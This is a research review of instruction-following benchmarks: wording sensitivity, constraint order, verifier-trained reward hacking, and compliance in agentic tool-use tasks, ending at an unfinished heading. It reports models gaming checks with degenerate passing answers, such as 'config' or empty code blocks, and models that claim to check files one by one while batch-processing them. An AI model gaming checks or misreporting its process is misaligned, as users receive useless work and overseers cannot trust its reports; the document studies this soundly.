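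IFBench rank is also only weakly related to overall capability. MiniMax-M3 is near the top of IFBench, but in June it scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 55 for GPT-5.5.

It is unclear how much of the rise from below 50% to 83% comes from models getting better at following constraints in general. IFBench's constraints and verifiers have been public since July 2025, so developers could have tuned their models to them, as they did with IFEval's. Most of the models Vasileva tested in 2026 failed more than half of the prompts with three constraints. Those constraints may be harder than IFBench's, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model scoring 83% on IFBench would score 83% on other constraints.

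### The same word count in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether rewording a request for a set number of words affects how well models comply. Their test, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the wording of the constraint and had each model answer every version three times. A program counted every word in the reply, including any heading or introduction.

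The October 2026 study covers up to 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The main results leave out two Gemini models whose saved answers almost never passed, apparently because of a technical problem. The table combines three rounds of testing, so the last column gives the baseline from the same round, which is the result for "Answer using exactly N words". The round with a 54.9% baseline used nine models and the others used eleven.

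| Wording | Answers with the right count | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 49.5% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 49.5% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% | 54.9% |
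| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% | 54.9% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 49.2% |

Much of the drop may come from putting the number at the end of the sentence rather than from negative wording. Two of the negative versions did about as well as the baseline, while two versions that end with the number, one negative and one not, did much worse. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negative, lowered scores by 18.2 points. In the same nine models, "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered them by 21.1 points, only slightly more.

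Every version in the table that contains the phrase "exactly N words" stayed within seven points of the baseline, while the others all lost more than eight. Models may have seen that phrase often in training and learned to respond to it. If so, the wording effect is a smaller version of the overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues describe. But Zhan and colleagues didn't design the test to check this, and the pattern rests on about a dozen wordings.

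Confusion about the meaning can't explain all of the drop. All five people who read the instructions agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" asks for exactly N words, yet the models scored 12.2 points lower on it than on the baseline. Some other versions are so awkward that few users would write them, so the worst figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The sentence with the number at the end is more worrying because it is normal English.

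The effect was not limited to exact counts, but it changed with the constraint:

- When an answer had to use a keyword exactly once, six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with positive wording and 44.3% with "avoid" wording. They mostly failed by leaving the keyword out, which suggests that they treated it as banned.
- When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the same change lowered the rate only from 89.4% to 80.6%.
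- When the whole reply had to be valid JSON with given fields, "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for positive wording.

So there is no general rule against saying "avoid", and a wording that helps with one constraint may hurt with another.

### When the wording changes the ranking

Rewording a constraint affected some models more than others in WISE, so a benchmark with one fixed wording may not rank models correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 came first of the eleven models with "Answer using exactly N words" but fifth with "Use no word count except N". With the second wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first place and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Between those two wordings, 13 of the 54 model pairs without a tie (24.1%) changed order. For the other four wordings in that round, the share ranged from 7.4% to 18.5%. Chance may explain some of these reversals, since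 each score covers only 100 tasks and some models are close together.

The test conditions also limit how widely these results apply. The answers were only 5 to 12 words long, and Zhan and colleagues capped each output at 120 tokens and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. A model that can draft a sentence and count its words before replying might do well with any of these wordings. The results are most relevant to short text that a model writes quickly, such as a button label or a form field, and least relevant to a long report from a reasoning model.

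### Passing every version of a prompt

WISE compares average results for each wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025) applies a stricter test by checking whether a model passes all of several related versions of a prompt. Its benchmark, IFEval++, gives each of IFEval's 541 prompts nine variants. Three reword the prompt, three add a constraint, and three change a detail of the constraint or the task. For example, a blog post of "at least 400 words" becomes one of "around 450 words".

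The measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which the model passes the original and all nine variants. The table shows four of the 46 models. For each of the three middle columns, the model must pass the original and the three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With extra constraints | With changed details | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
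| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's drop from 95.9% to 78.4% reflects more than rewording, which on its own had the smallest effect, at 5.5 points. The extra constraints aren't scored, but they still give the model more to do, and "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400".

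Some of the drop also comes from requiring the model to pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It did better because its failures cluster on the same difficult prompts. With the same group score, it could have passed as many as 97.8% of all the prompts, if it had failed only one version in each group it didn't complete.

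Reliable@10 shows differences between models that IFEval does not show. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10. Even a small change to a number can cause failures. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made the model fail many prompts that it had passed.

Asking the model doesn't help users find a wording it will reliably follow. When two small Qwen models rated how likely they were to follow a given prompt, their ratings predicted success barely better than chance. More reasoning usually made models more reliable, especially GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. The largest gains came from generating several answers and using a program to choose one that passed. Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B with one.

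### Does the order of constraints matter?

Three studies got different results on constraint order. *Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do best when the hardest constraints come first. Purpura and colleagues found that some models favor early constraints and others favor late ones. Vasileva found that order had almost no effect.

Zeng and colleagues gave six older models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, 24,000 prompts with seven constraints each. They measured how often models met each type of constraint to gauge its difficulty, then arranged the constraints in 12 orders, from easiest first to hardest first. Putting the hardest first raised the share of constraints Llama 3 8B met from 53.3% to 61.0%, but the share of prompts on which it met all seven rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

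The benefit of putting the hardest constraints first may come from which constraints move early, such as the language, rather than from their difficulty. With this order, Llama 3 8B's rate more than doubled for writing in a given language (from 28.2% to 67.1%) and for avoiding commas (from 23.3% to 53.1%). Length was the hardest type, but its rate rose only from 27.5% to 30.0%. The orders tested don't distinguish between these explanations.

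The same study found that order mattered much more when a user added the constraints one message at a time and the model revised its answer after each. Llama 3 8B's per-constraint rate then ranged from 44.5% to 70.7% depending on the order. But a revision can undo something the model got right earlier, which can't happen in the same way when all the constraints arrive together.

In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues tested models on lists of 1 to 20 constraints. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. Late positions exist only in long lists, and nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15 constraints, so late constraints would look harder even if order had no effect. That could explain why some models seemed to do better on early constraints, but it can't explain why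 three did better on late ones.

Gemini and Claude also did unusually well at position 19 and abruptly worse at position 20. A general preference for late constraints would not produce that pattern. Only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts have a 20th constraint, so the drop may depend on which constraints happened to come last.

Vasileva controlled for list length by shuffling the constraints and comparing positions only among prompts with the same number of constraints. The absolute correlation between a constraint's position and whether models met it averaged 0.029. Models met early constraints slightly more often in prompts with five or ten constraints, and late ones slightly more often in prompts with three or eleven.

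Even a correlation of 0.029 would correspond to a gap of about four percentage points between the first and last of seven constraints, if it was calculated from single pass-or-fail verdicts and models met about half of the constraints. That is not far below the gaps of roughly five and seven points that Zeng and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B in single prompts. The two studies disagree more about whether the effect has a consistent direction than about its size.

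Several differences between the studies could account for that. Vasileva's result pools 15 models, so if some follow early constraints better and others follow late ones better, the effects could cancel out. Shuffling also rarely produces the extreme orders that Zeng and colleagues compared. With seven constraints of different difficulty, only one order in 5,040 runs from hardest to easiest. And if only a few constraint types benefit from coming first, an average over 36 types will mostly hide the effect.

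An office manager who gives a model five compatible constraints has little reason to worry about their order. Order may matter more when constraints conflict. One study found that models favored the later constraint, while another often found the reverse. A developer who sends the same long list of constraints thousands of times can test a few orders on their model, which is more reliable than a general rule.

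### What one benchmark score supports

Grok 4.3 scored 83.3% on IFBench's 58 types of constraint, as IFBench words them. That score alone doesn't show that Grok 4.3 will satisfy 83% of the constraints its users write, or that it follows instructions better than MiniMax-M3. A lead supports the claim that one model is better only if it is larger than chance would produce and holds when the constraints are reworded.

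Zhan and colleagues propose reporting a model's average score over several wordings, its score on the worst wording, and the gap between its best and worst scores. For their first six wordings, with all eleven models combined, the average is 42.5%, the worst is 28.9% and the gap is 21.2 points. The usual single score, 49.5%, is close to the best of the six. A developer who writes a prompt once and uses it for months would learn from the gap how much they could gain by trying other wordings.

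These figures depend on which wordings the evaluator includes. In the round that used the same models and tasks but tested more versions with "avoid", "no" and "except", the average was 32.0% and the worst was 18.7%. An evaluator could make almost any model look bad by adding enough strange wordings. An average is more meaningful if the wordings come from real prompts and are weighted by how often people use them. Evaluators should publish the list of wordings with the worst result.

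A model's score on its worst wording is also a less demanding measure than the share of tasks it passes with every wording. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks with each of two wordings but fails different tasks each time. Its worst-wording score is 90%, but it passes only 80% of tasks with both wordings. The worst-wording score is more useful to a developer choosing one wording for everyone, while the share passed with every wording is more useful to a company whose customers phrase the same request differently.

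Testing ten versions of every prompt requires ten times as many answers, which is expensive with reasoning models. Two or three ordinary wordings would be enough to show whether the same model stays ahead, which is usually what people want to know from a ranking.

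## Can a response pass every check and still fail the user?

Yes, and leading models sometimes produce such responses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), by Yoon, Seo and colleagues, describes a prompt that asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to explain something and include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and IFBench's verifier gave it full credit. When the researchers sent the request without the constraint, the model gave a proper explanation. Judge models rated the explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the earlier reply 2.00.

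The study scored every answer twice. IFBench's verifiers tested whether it met the constraints, using the loose check. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request, ignoring the constraints. Leading models with higher compliance tended to have lower answer quality. In a second comparison, all the models did well on the request alone, but their ratings fell when the prompt included a constraint, and fell most for the models that complied most. Artificial Analysis and several developers report only the compliance score, so a model can rise in an IFBench ranking while its answers get worse.

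Even constraints that are easy to follow can make answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested bans on items such as commas, semicolons and the word "the". Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, followed these bans 93.7% and 95.6% of the time on average, but the quality of the compliant answers fell sharply.

### How training on verifiers can cause it

In RLVR, the reward depends only on the verifier's output. A full explanation and a one-word answer earn the same reward if both meet the constraint, and the one-word answer has fewer chances to break a rule. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

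One IFBench prompt asks for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. A small model passed before RLVR with a three-sentence explanation that the judge rated 7 out of 10, and passed after RLVR with the single word "config", which the judge rated 1. Pyatkin and colleagues give an earlier example, a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The constraints included a minimum of 972 words and several required keywords, and the trained model responded by repeating the keywords in bold over and over.

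Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained the models on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. Prompts with constraints on individual words showed the largest gain in compliance and the largest loss of quality, and their answers became much shorter.

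Released models show the same pattern. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model family, published versions from before and after the RLVR stage. In all three matched pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. OLMo's RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so these pairs can't show that training on constraints caused the drop. The five small-model runs are better evidence because they used only prompts with constraints.

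Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen this side effect in 2025. After RLVR, their Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They then added a reward model to the training. An answer that earned some reward from the verifier gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the model scored only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% after plain RLVR and 25.5% before training.

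### Rewarding answers that still fit the request

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF, short for "Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following". It starts from Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability. If x is the request, c the constraints and y an answer, then:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The left side is the probability of the answer given the request and the constraints, which training should make as high as possible for good answers. The denominator is the same for every answer, so only the two terms in the numerator matter. The first is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, and a verifier can stand in for it. RLVR leaves out the second, which is how likely the answer would be if the user had made only the request.

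One prompt that shows the omission asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original Qwen3-1.7B's answer had an average log-likelihood of −1.25 given only the request, or a typical probability of about 29% per token. The RLVR version gave a one-sentence definition followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That answer's average log-likelihood was −5.05, or about 0.6% per token, and the judge rated it 2 out of 10.

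Simply rewarding likelihood doesn't work either, because the most likely text is often repetitive. CALIF therefore rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range:

1. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is given only the request. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower limit, and the answer written without them sets the upper limit.
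3. During training, a verifier gives each new answer a reward equal to the share of constraints it meets.
4. If the answer meets at least one constraint and its likelihood is within the range, it earns a bonus of 0.1.
5. If its likelihood is below the range, it keeps the verifier's reward but gets no bonus. If its likelihood is above the range, the whole reward is zero.

Sometimes the lower limit is higher than the upper one, in which case no answer gets a bonus and answers above the upper limit still get nothing.

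The bonus is small, but the training compares eight answers to the same prompt. If all eight meet every constraint, plain RLVR has no reason to prefer any of them, whereas CALIF favors those that also fit the request. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show what each part of the method does:

| Training | Compliance | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
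| RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| RLVR plus a bonus for likelihood, with no limits | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The model again learns to write very short answers without the lower limit, and its answers get longer and worse without the upper limit. A more common safeguard is to penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, but when Yoon and colleagues made that penalty strong enough to preserve quality, compliance rose only to 23.0%.

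Across the five settings, CALIF raised average compliance to 34.64% and left average quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Its compliance was 10.3 percentage points lower than RLVR's, and its compliance gain was 43% as large. Some of the responses that passed only under RLVR were presumably answers like "config", which a user wouldn't miss, but the study doesn't report how many.

CALIF may also miss some good answers. If the original model ignores a constraint, the lower limit comes from an answer that violates it. A good answer that meets an unusual constraint could be less likely than that answer and so get no bonus.

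Training with a judge model is a serious alternative to CALIF. On Qwen3-4B with reasoning, a bonus based on a larger model's ratings gave higher quality than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) and slightly lower compliance (41.0% against 43.3%). The quality comparison is biased toward the judge because training and evaluation used the same rating prompt. CALIF's clearer advantage is its lower cost, since it needs no second model. None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well either method would work on a leading model.

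### Empty code blocks and copied sentences

A model can also do the requested task but meet a constraint in a way that serves no purpose. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, for example, Vasileva found empty code blocks in 82.4% of passing answers to prompts that asked for code blocks. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Counting empty blocks as failures would have lowered the pass rate for this constraint from 67% to about 12%. According to the benchmark's description, the verifier requires non-empty blocks, but the program evidently did not enforce this.

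Llama 3.1 405B used another shortcut to pass the prompt for sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards. It repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guarantees matching lengths. Claude 4.7 Opus narrowly failed the same prompt, though a reader would probably find its text better than Llama's repetitive one. Such copying accounted for 83.3% of Llama's passes on the constraint, compared with at most 8% for the Claude models.

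Vasileva argues that these gaps don't affect the benchmark's main findings because no single constraint drives them. That is reasonable for the overall decline as prompts gain constraints, but the pass rates for these two constraints overstate how often models did what a user would want.

Training can teach similar shortcuts. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass by returning "<<title>>", which has the brackets but no actual title. The researchers also saw models fill lists with dummy entries, repeat a letter to reach a required count and copy section markers without writing the sections.

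To measure this, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts that invite such shortcuts and kept them out of the reward, so that training couldn't teach the model to avoid detection. When only scripts checked the answers during training, models took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of the traps. The researchers then added a judge model to check whether the answer does what the user intended, and rewarded an answer only if it passed both the judge and the other checks. In their main comparison, this cut the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without the judge still took shortcuts often, even though it scored 90.0% on IFEval.

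Another shortcut is to copy the constraint into the response. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied constraints into its articles more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and that Llama 3.3 70B did so more than Llama 3 8B. The answer about relativistic speed also copies its constraint, with the sentence "Every sentence ends with an emoji."

### Is the drop in quality real?

The quality ratings come from judge models, which can be wrong. Yoon and colleagues had the judges rate each answer against the request alone, without the constraints, so the judges may have marked answers down for features that the user asked for. For example, one prompt requires a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, which would look strange to anyone who didn't know about the constraint. The rating prompt also asks about depth and creativity, which probably favors longer answers. Only one judge, GPT-5.6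 Sol, rated the answers in the training experiments.

One of the study's comparisons avoids much of this problem. On prompts where a model met the constraints both before and after RLVR, quality fell by 1.26 points. Both answers had the required features, so a judge's bias against those features can't easily explain the fall. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 2.05 points. With CALIF, the changes for the same two groups were +0.01 and −0.28, which suggests that the judge doesn't lower scores much just because an answer meets a constraint.

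Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested models on maths problems, coding tasks and questions that require combining several facts, all of which have answers that can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. They kept only the tasks a model had solved and turned five features of its correct answer, such as length and method, into constraints. The model then had to solve the same task under those constraints, which its first answer already met.

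Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these tasks again on average, and 85.0% of the fact-combining questions. Many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved only 64.9% to 82.3% on average. In a separate test of maths problems with required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the constraints but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of constraints. The test starts with only tasks the model has already solved, so changing the prompt can lower the score but can't raise it. Qi and colleagues checked this by rewriting maths prompts at greater length without adding constraints. Six models then solved an average of 94.6% of the problems again, compared with 89.4% with constraints. About half of the loss in that test therefore came from rewriting the prompt rather than from the constraints themselves. Telling the models to put the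 correct solution first made little difference.

The same study is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. Among models built on Qwen2.5, those trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems tended to keep more of their accuracy under constraints than those fine-tuned on long worked solutions. The reinforcement-learning models were rewarded for solving the problem, whereas RLVR for instruction-following rewards only meeting the constraints.

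Another objection is that some constraints are artificial. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that IFBench's constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". One requires a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, which is unlikely to produce a good summary. The researchers checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but an answer can satisfy both and still read badly. An empty code block may even be the sensible choice in an essay on renewable energy, since the essay doesn't need code.

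Artificial constraints probably make the drop larger than it would be in ordinary use. But the damage from RLVR also appeared on three benchmarks with more varied requirements, including FollowBench and AdvancedIF. Yoon and colleagues compared five models on nine measures from these benchmarks. RLVR improved on the original model in only 14 of the 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. RLVR beat CALIF only on format, the category closest to the training constraints.

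Short answers are sometimes right. A user who asks for a yes or no wants one word, and a judge that looks for depth would underrate that answer. But the worst examples here had no such reason to be short. A request to include exactly five numbers doesn't specify a length, and the limit on repeated words didn't require the answer "config", since the original model had met the same limit with a useful explanation.

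There is strong evidence that RLVR lowers answer quality in small models trained mainly on constraints. Leading models clearly give some useless answers that pass the checks, but their average loss of quality is harder to estimate. Their developers trained them in many different ways, and the judges who rated them did not score how well the answers handled the constraints.

### Scoring the request and the constraints together

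Suppose the office manager receives this email: "Order 4417. 14 March. Noted. Thank you. Regards." It includes the date and the order number, has five sentences by a simple count, and doesn't use the word "urgent". A lenient judge might accept the tone as formal. The email would then get full marks on any measure that covers only the constraints, even though it leaves out the request for the supplier to move the delivery.

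A combined score needs a separate verdict on whether the answer does the requested task. InFoBench's checklists already include questions about the request, so it would probably catch the problem with this email. The judge should see the constraints so that it doesn't penalize an answer for a feature the user wanted. It should also know what the user needs, because a one-word reply can fully answer one request and be useless for another.

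The evaluator then has to count the answers that pass both parts, because that number can't be worked out from the two separate averages. If 45% of answers meet the constraints and 40% answer the request adequately, anywhere from 0% to 40% of all answers could do both. Guo and colleagues use this kind of joint rule as a training reward, and a benchmark could use it as a score.

It also helps to run the same requests without constraints, as Yoon and colleagues did. If a model fails both versions, the constraint may not be the problem. If it fails only the constrained version, the evaluator can check whether another model completed the task and satisfied the constraint, which would show that the prompt was reasonable.

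Better verifiers would catch some of the shortcuts. A program can easily reject empty code blocks or repeated sentences, but each new rule covers only the tricks that someone has already noticed. Trap prompts that are not used in training, like those in *IFDECORATOR*, can show whether a model has learned to look for such tricks.

All this makes evaluation more expensive and less repeatable. A program can check whether a response fulfils the request when the task has a known answer, as in maths, but most writing tasks need a judge model, which makes errors. Evaluators can limit the effect of those errors by having people rate a sample. For *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, three professional linguists rated 200 prompts and answers separately for constraint adherence, helpfulness and overall quality. Separate ratings show whether answers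 became less helpful as compliance improved, which a single overall rating can hide.

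## Do single-prompt scores predict compliance in longer work?

As far as anyone has measured, single-prompt scores only weakly predict compliance in longer work. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) compared 13 models' IFBench scores with how well the models kept to one instruction over a conversation. It found a moderate link in some tests and no clear link in the others.

Suppose the office manager gives a model access to the company's files and email, and types this:

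> Move the March deliveries for all 50 suppliers. Open each supplier's file separately before you write. Show me the first email before you send the rest, and keep every email to five sentences.

This task differs from a request for one email in three ways. Some constraints may come from sources other than the manager, since the email tool may limit how many messages can go out in an hour and a supplier's file may include a rule that changes need a signature. Two of the manager's conditions are about how the model works, and nobody could tell from the finished emails whether it opened each file separately. By the fortieth email, the first 39 are part of the prompt, so the model can end up copying a six-sentence email from near the start.

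Short tests can make models look more obedient than they are in longer work. When Laddha and colleagues gave gpt-oss models pairs of short conflicting instructions, the models followed the operator's instruction, which came first, 76% to 85% of the time. When the same instructions were placed inside realistic system prompts, files and notes, the models followed the operator's only 46% to 70% of the time. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of where a rule appears. In one version of each scenario the user states the rule, and in another the model can find it only in an internal document, such as a finance procedure that requires two signatures before a payment. A third version has no rule, to check whether models hold back unnecessarily.

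### Long prompts and limits on tools

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how well models follow the constraints in agents' prompts. It combines the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user queries to make 707 prompts, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%, and QwQ-32B met every constraint in the largest share of prompts, 27.2%. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but met only 58.5% of the constraints in AGENTIF. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was less than five points behind GPT-4o.

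Constraints that apply only under some condition were especially hard, and GPT-4o met 35.1% of them. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had failed and removed the condition, so that the constraint always applied. The models then met more than 30% of them, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition held. However, AGENTIF tests only single replies to long prompts, not compliance over longer work.

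*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow constraints throughout a task. Each of its 200 tasks has one or more questions that the model must answer using tools, along with about seven types of constraint. These include a limit on the number of tool calls, a requirement to get authorization before opening certain data, and a length for the final answer. A program checks every step and notifies the model when it has broken a constraint.

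The strict score counts a task only if the model answers every question correctly and never breaks a constraint. The lenient score forgives violations that the model later corrects. These are the results from March 2026 with reasoning switched on, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
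| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude was better at correcting its violations after feedback. It corrected 65% of them, while o3 corrected only 19%. Which score matters more depends on the tool. A forbidden call that the tool rejects causes only a short delay, but the model can't undo a call that sends an email to a supplier.

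A wrong answer also fails the strict measure, so these scores probably understate how often the models followed the constraints. Even so, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. Models most often made too many tool calls or left required content out of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that models make extra calls because training rewards them for finishing the task by trial and error without penalizing the attempts.

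*MultiVerse* (November 2026) tests newer models on tool-use tasks with added instructions about behavior. It runs them in five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Three of the four most compliant models were GPT models, and GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of instructions about when to ask the user and when to go ahead. Across all models, however, that category had one of the highest violation rates, along with instructions about the content and format of replies and about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. Annotators kept adding instructions to the multi-turn tasks until a reference model failed, so the violation rates on those tasks describe hard cases rather than typical ones.

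### Instructions that leave no trace in the text

In May 2026, Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about procedure by comparing what models said with the log of their tool calls. The gap in the title is a simple difference:

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure − share in which it does

In the main experiment, models had to check 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process them all in a batch. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 said it would read each file individually and then used the batch tool. None of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier, followed the procedure in any of their ten sessions.

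That striking 0% comes from the mildest of four wordings, "check these files". The table gives the compliance rate for each wording:

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
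| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

When the user explicitly banned the shortcut, four of the six models avoided it at least 90% of the time. A deadline also helped, which is harder to explain because a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. In another experiment, a single correction from the user brought all 30 sessions into compliance.

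Compliance also depended on the procedure. Models told to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time, but models told to mask personal data before analysing it did so only 4% of the time, even though that task offered no batch tool. Shin attributes this to training that rewards the text a model writes. Written reasons make a reply look better, while the order in which a model scans, masks and analyses data isn't visible in the reply.

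Shin supports this with two theorems but concludes more than either proves. The first considers a reward that depends only on text and shows that two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently. Training on such a reward therefore does nothing to prevent a gap, but the theorem doesn't show that a gap must appear. The second uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory under which no analysis of a text can recover more about the model's behavior than the text contains. But a text can contain a good deal of information about behavior. For example, Shin's files have planted errors, and a report that misses them is evidence that the model didn't read the files properly.

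Nine people who saw only the models' replies recognized none of 15 compliant sessions by majority verdict. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would have got about five right, so the raters probably shared a bias against judging sessions compliant. Judge models classified 40% to 53% of the sessions correctly on average, while a program that read the tool log classified at least 95% correctly. Even without the theorems, these results support the practical advice to use the log to check whether a model opened each file. Ye and colleagues had used this approach two months before Shin to check the order and number of tool calls, although Shin describes process compliance as previously unmeasured.

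Explicit instructions don't always work in more realistic settings either. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests in which agents ran parts of a simulated business, sending emails and managing customer records. Telling the agents to comply with the EU's AI Act and data protection law did not reliably make them do so.

### When earlier replies set the wrong example

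Language models learn to continue patterns, which can conflict with following an instruction. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included an instruction to break a repeating pattern, and most of the larger models never managed to follow it. GPT-4 was among the few exceptions. *IHEval* (2025) measured how well models followed format rules in a system prompt. The average score fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with the rules.

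Camassa and Shiller tested the conflict more systematically. In their setup, a user asks once for a certain kind of answer throughout the conversation, such as a translation into Russian. The researchers then insert between one and 50 replies, written as if by the model, that do something else, such as translate into French. The user then asks a new question, and the researchers check whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern in the inserted replies.

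Averaged over all conversation lengths, the 13 models followed the instruction 43% of the time when it set a real task, such as translation or writing code in a given language, and 27% of the time when it asked for a fixed phrase. Individual models differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B followed 99% of the fixed-phrase instructions, while Qwen3 235B followed 1%.

Two extra tests on three of the models suggest why fixed phrases are worse. In one, the models had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", and they fell into the pattern about as easily as with fixed phrases. In the other, they wrote a few sentences of varied facts unrelated to the question, and they resisted the pattern at least as well as on the real tasks. The problem therefore seems to be repetitive output, whether or not the model has to think about the question. One would expect trouble with work such as writing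 fifty nearly identical emails to suppliers.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate on the real tasks from 57% to 92% and Hermes 4 70B's from 4% to 60%, although Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then copied the pattern anyway.

The setup is harsher than most real conversations because the model didn't write the misleading replies. A model that keeps its first few emails to five sentences creates a pattern that supports the instruction. The results apply best to a model that breaks the instruction early and isn't corrected, or one that takes over a conversation from a weaker model.

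### Silent changes to lawful instructions

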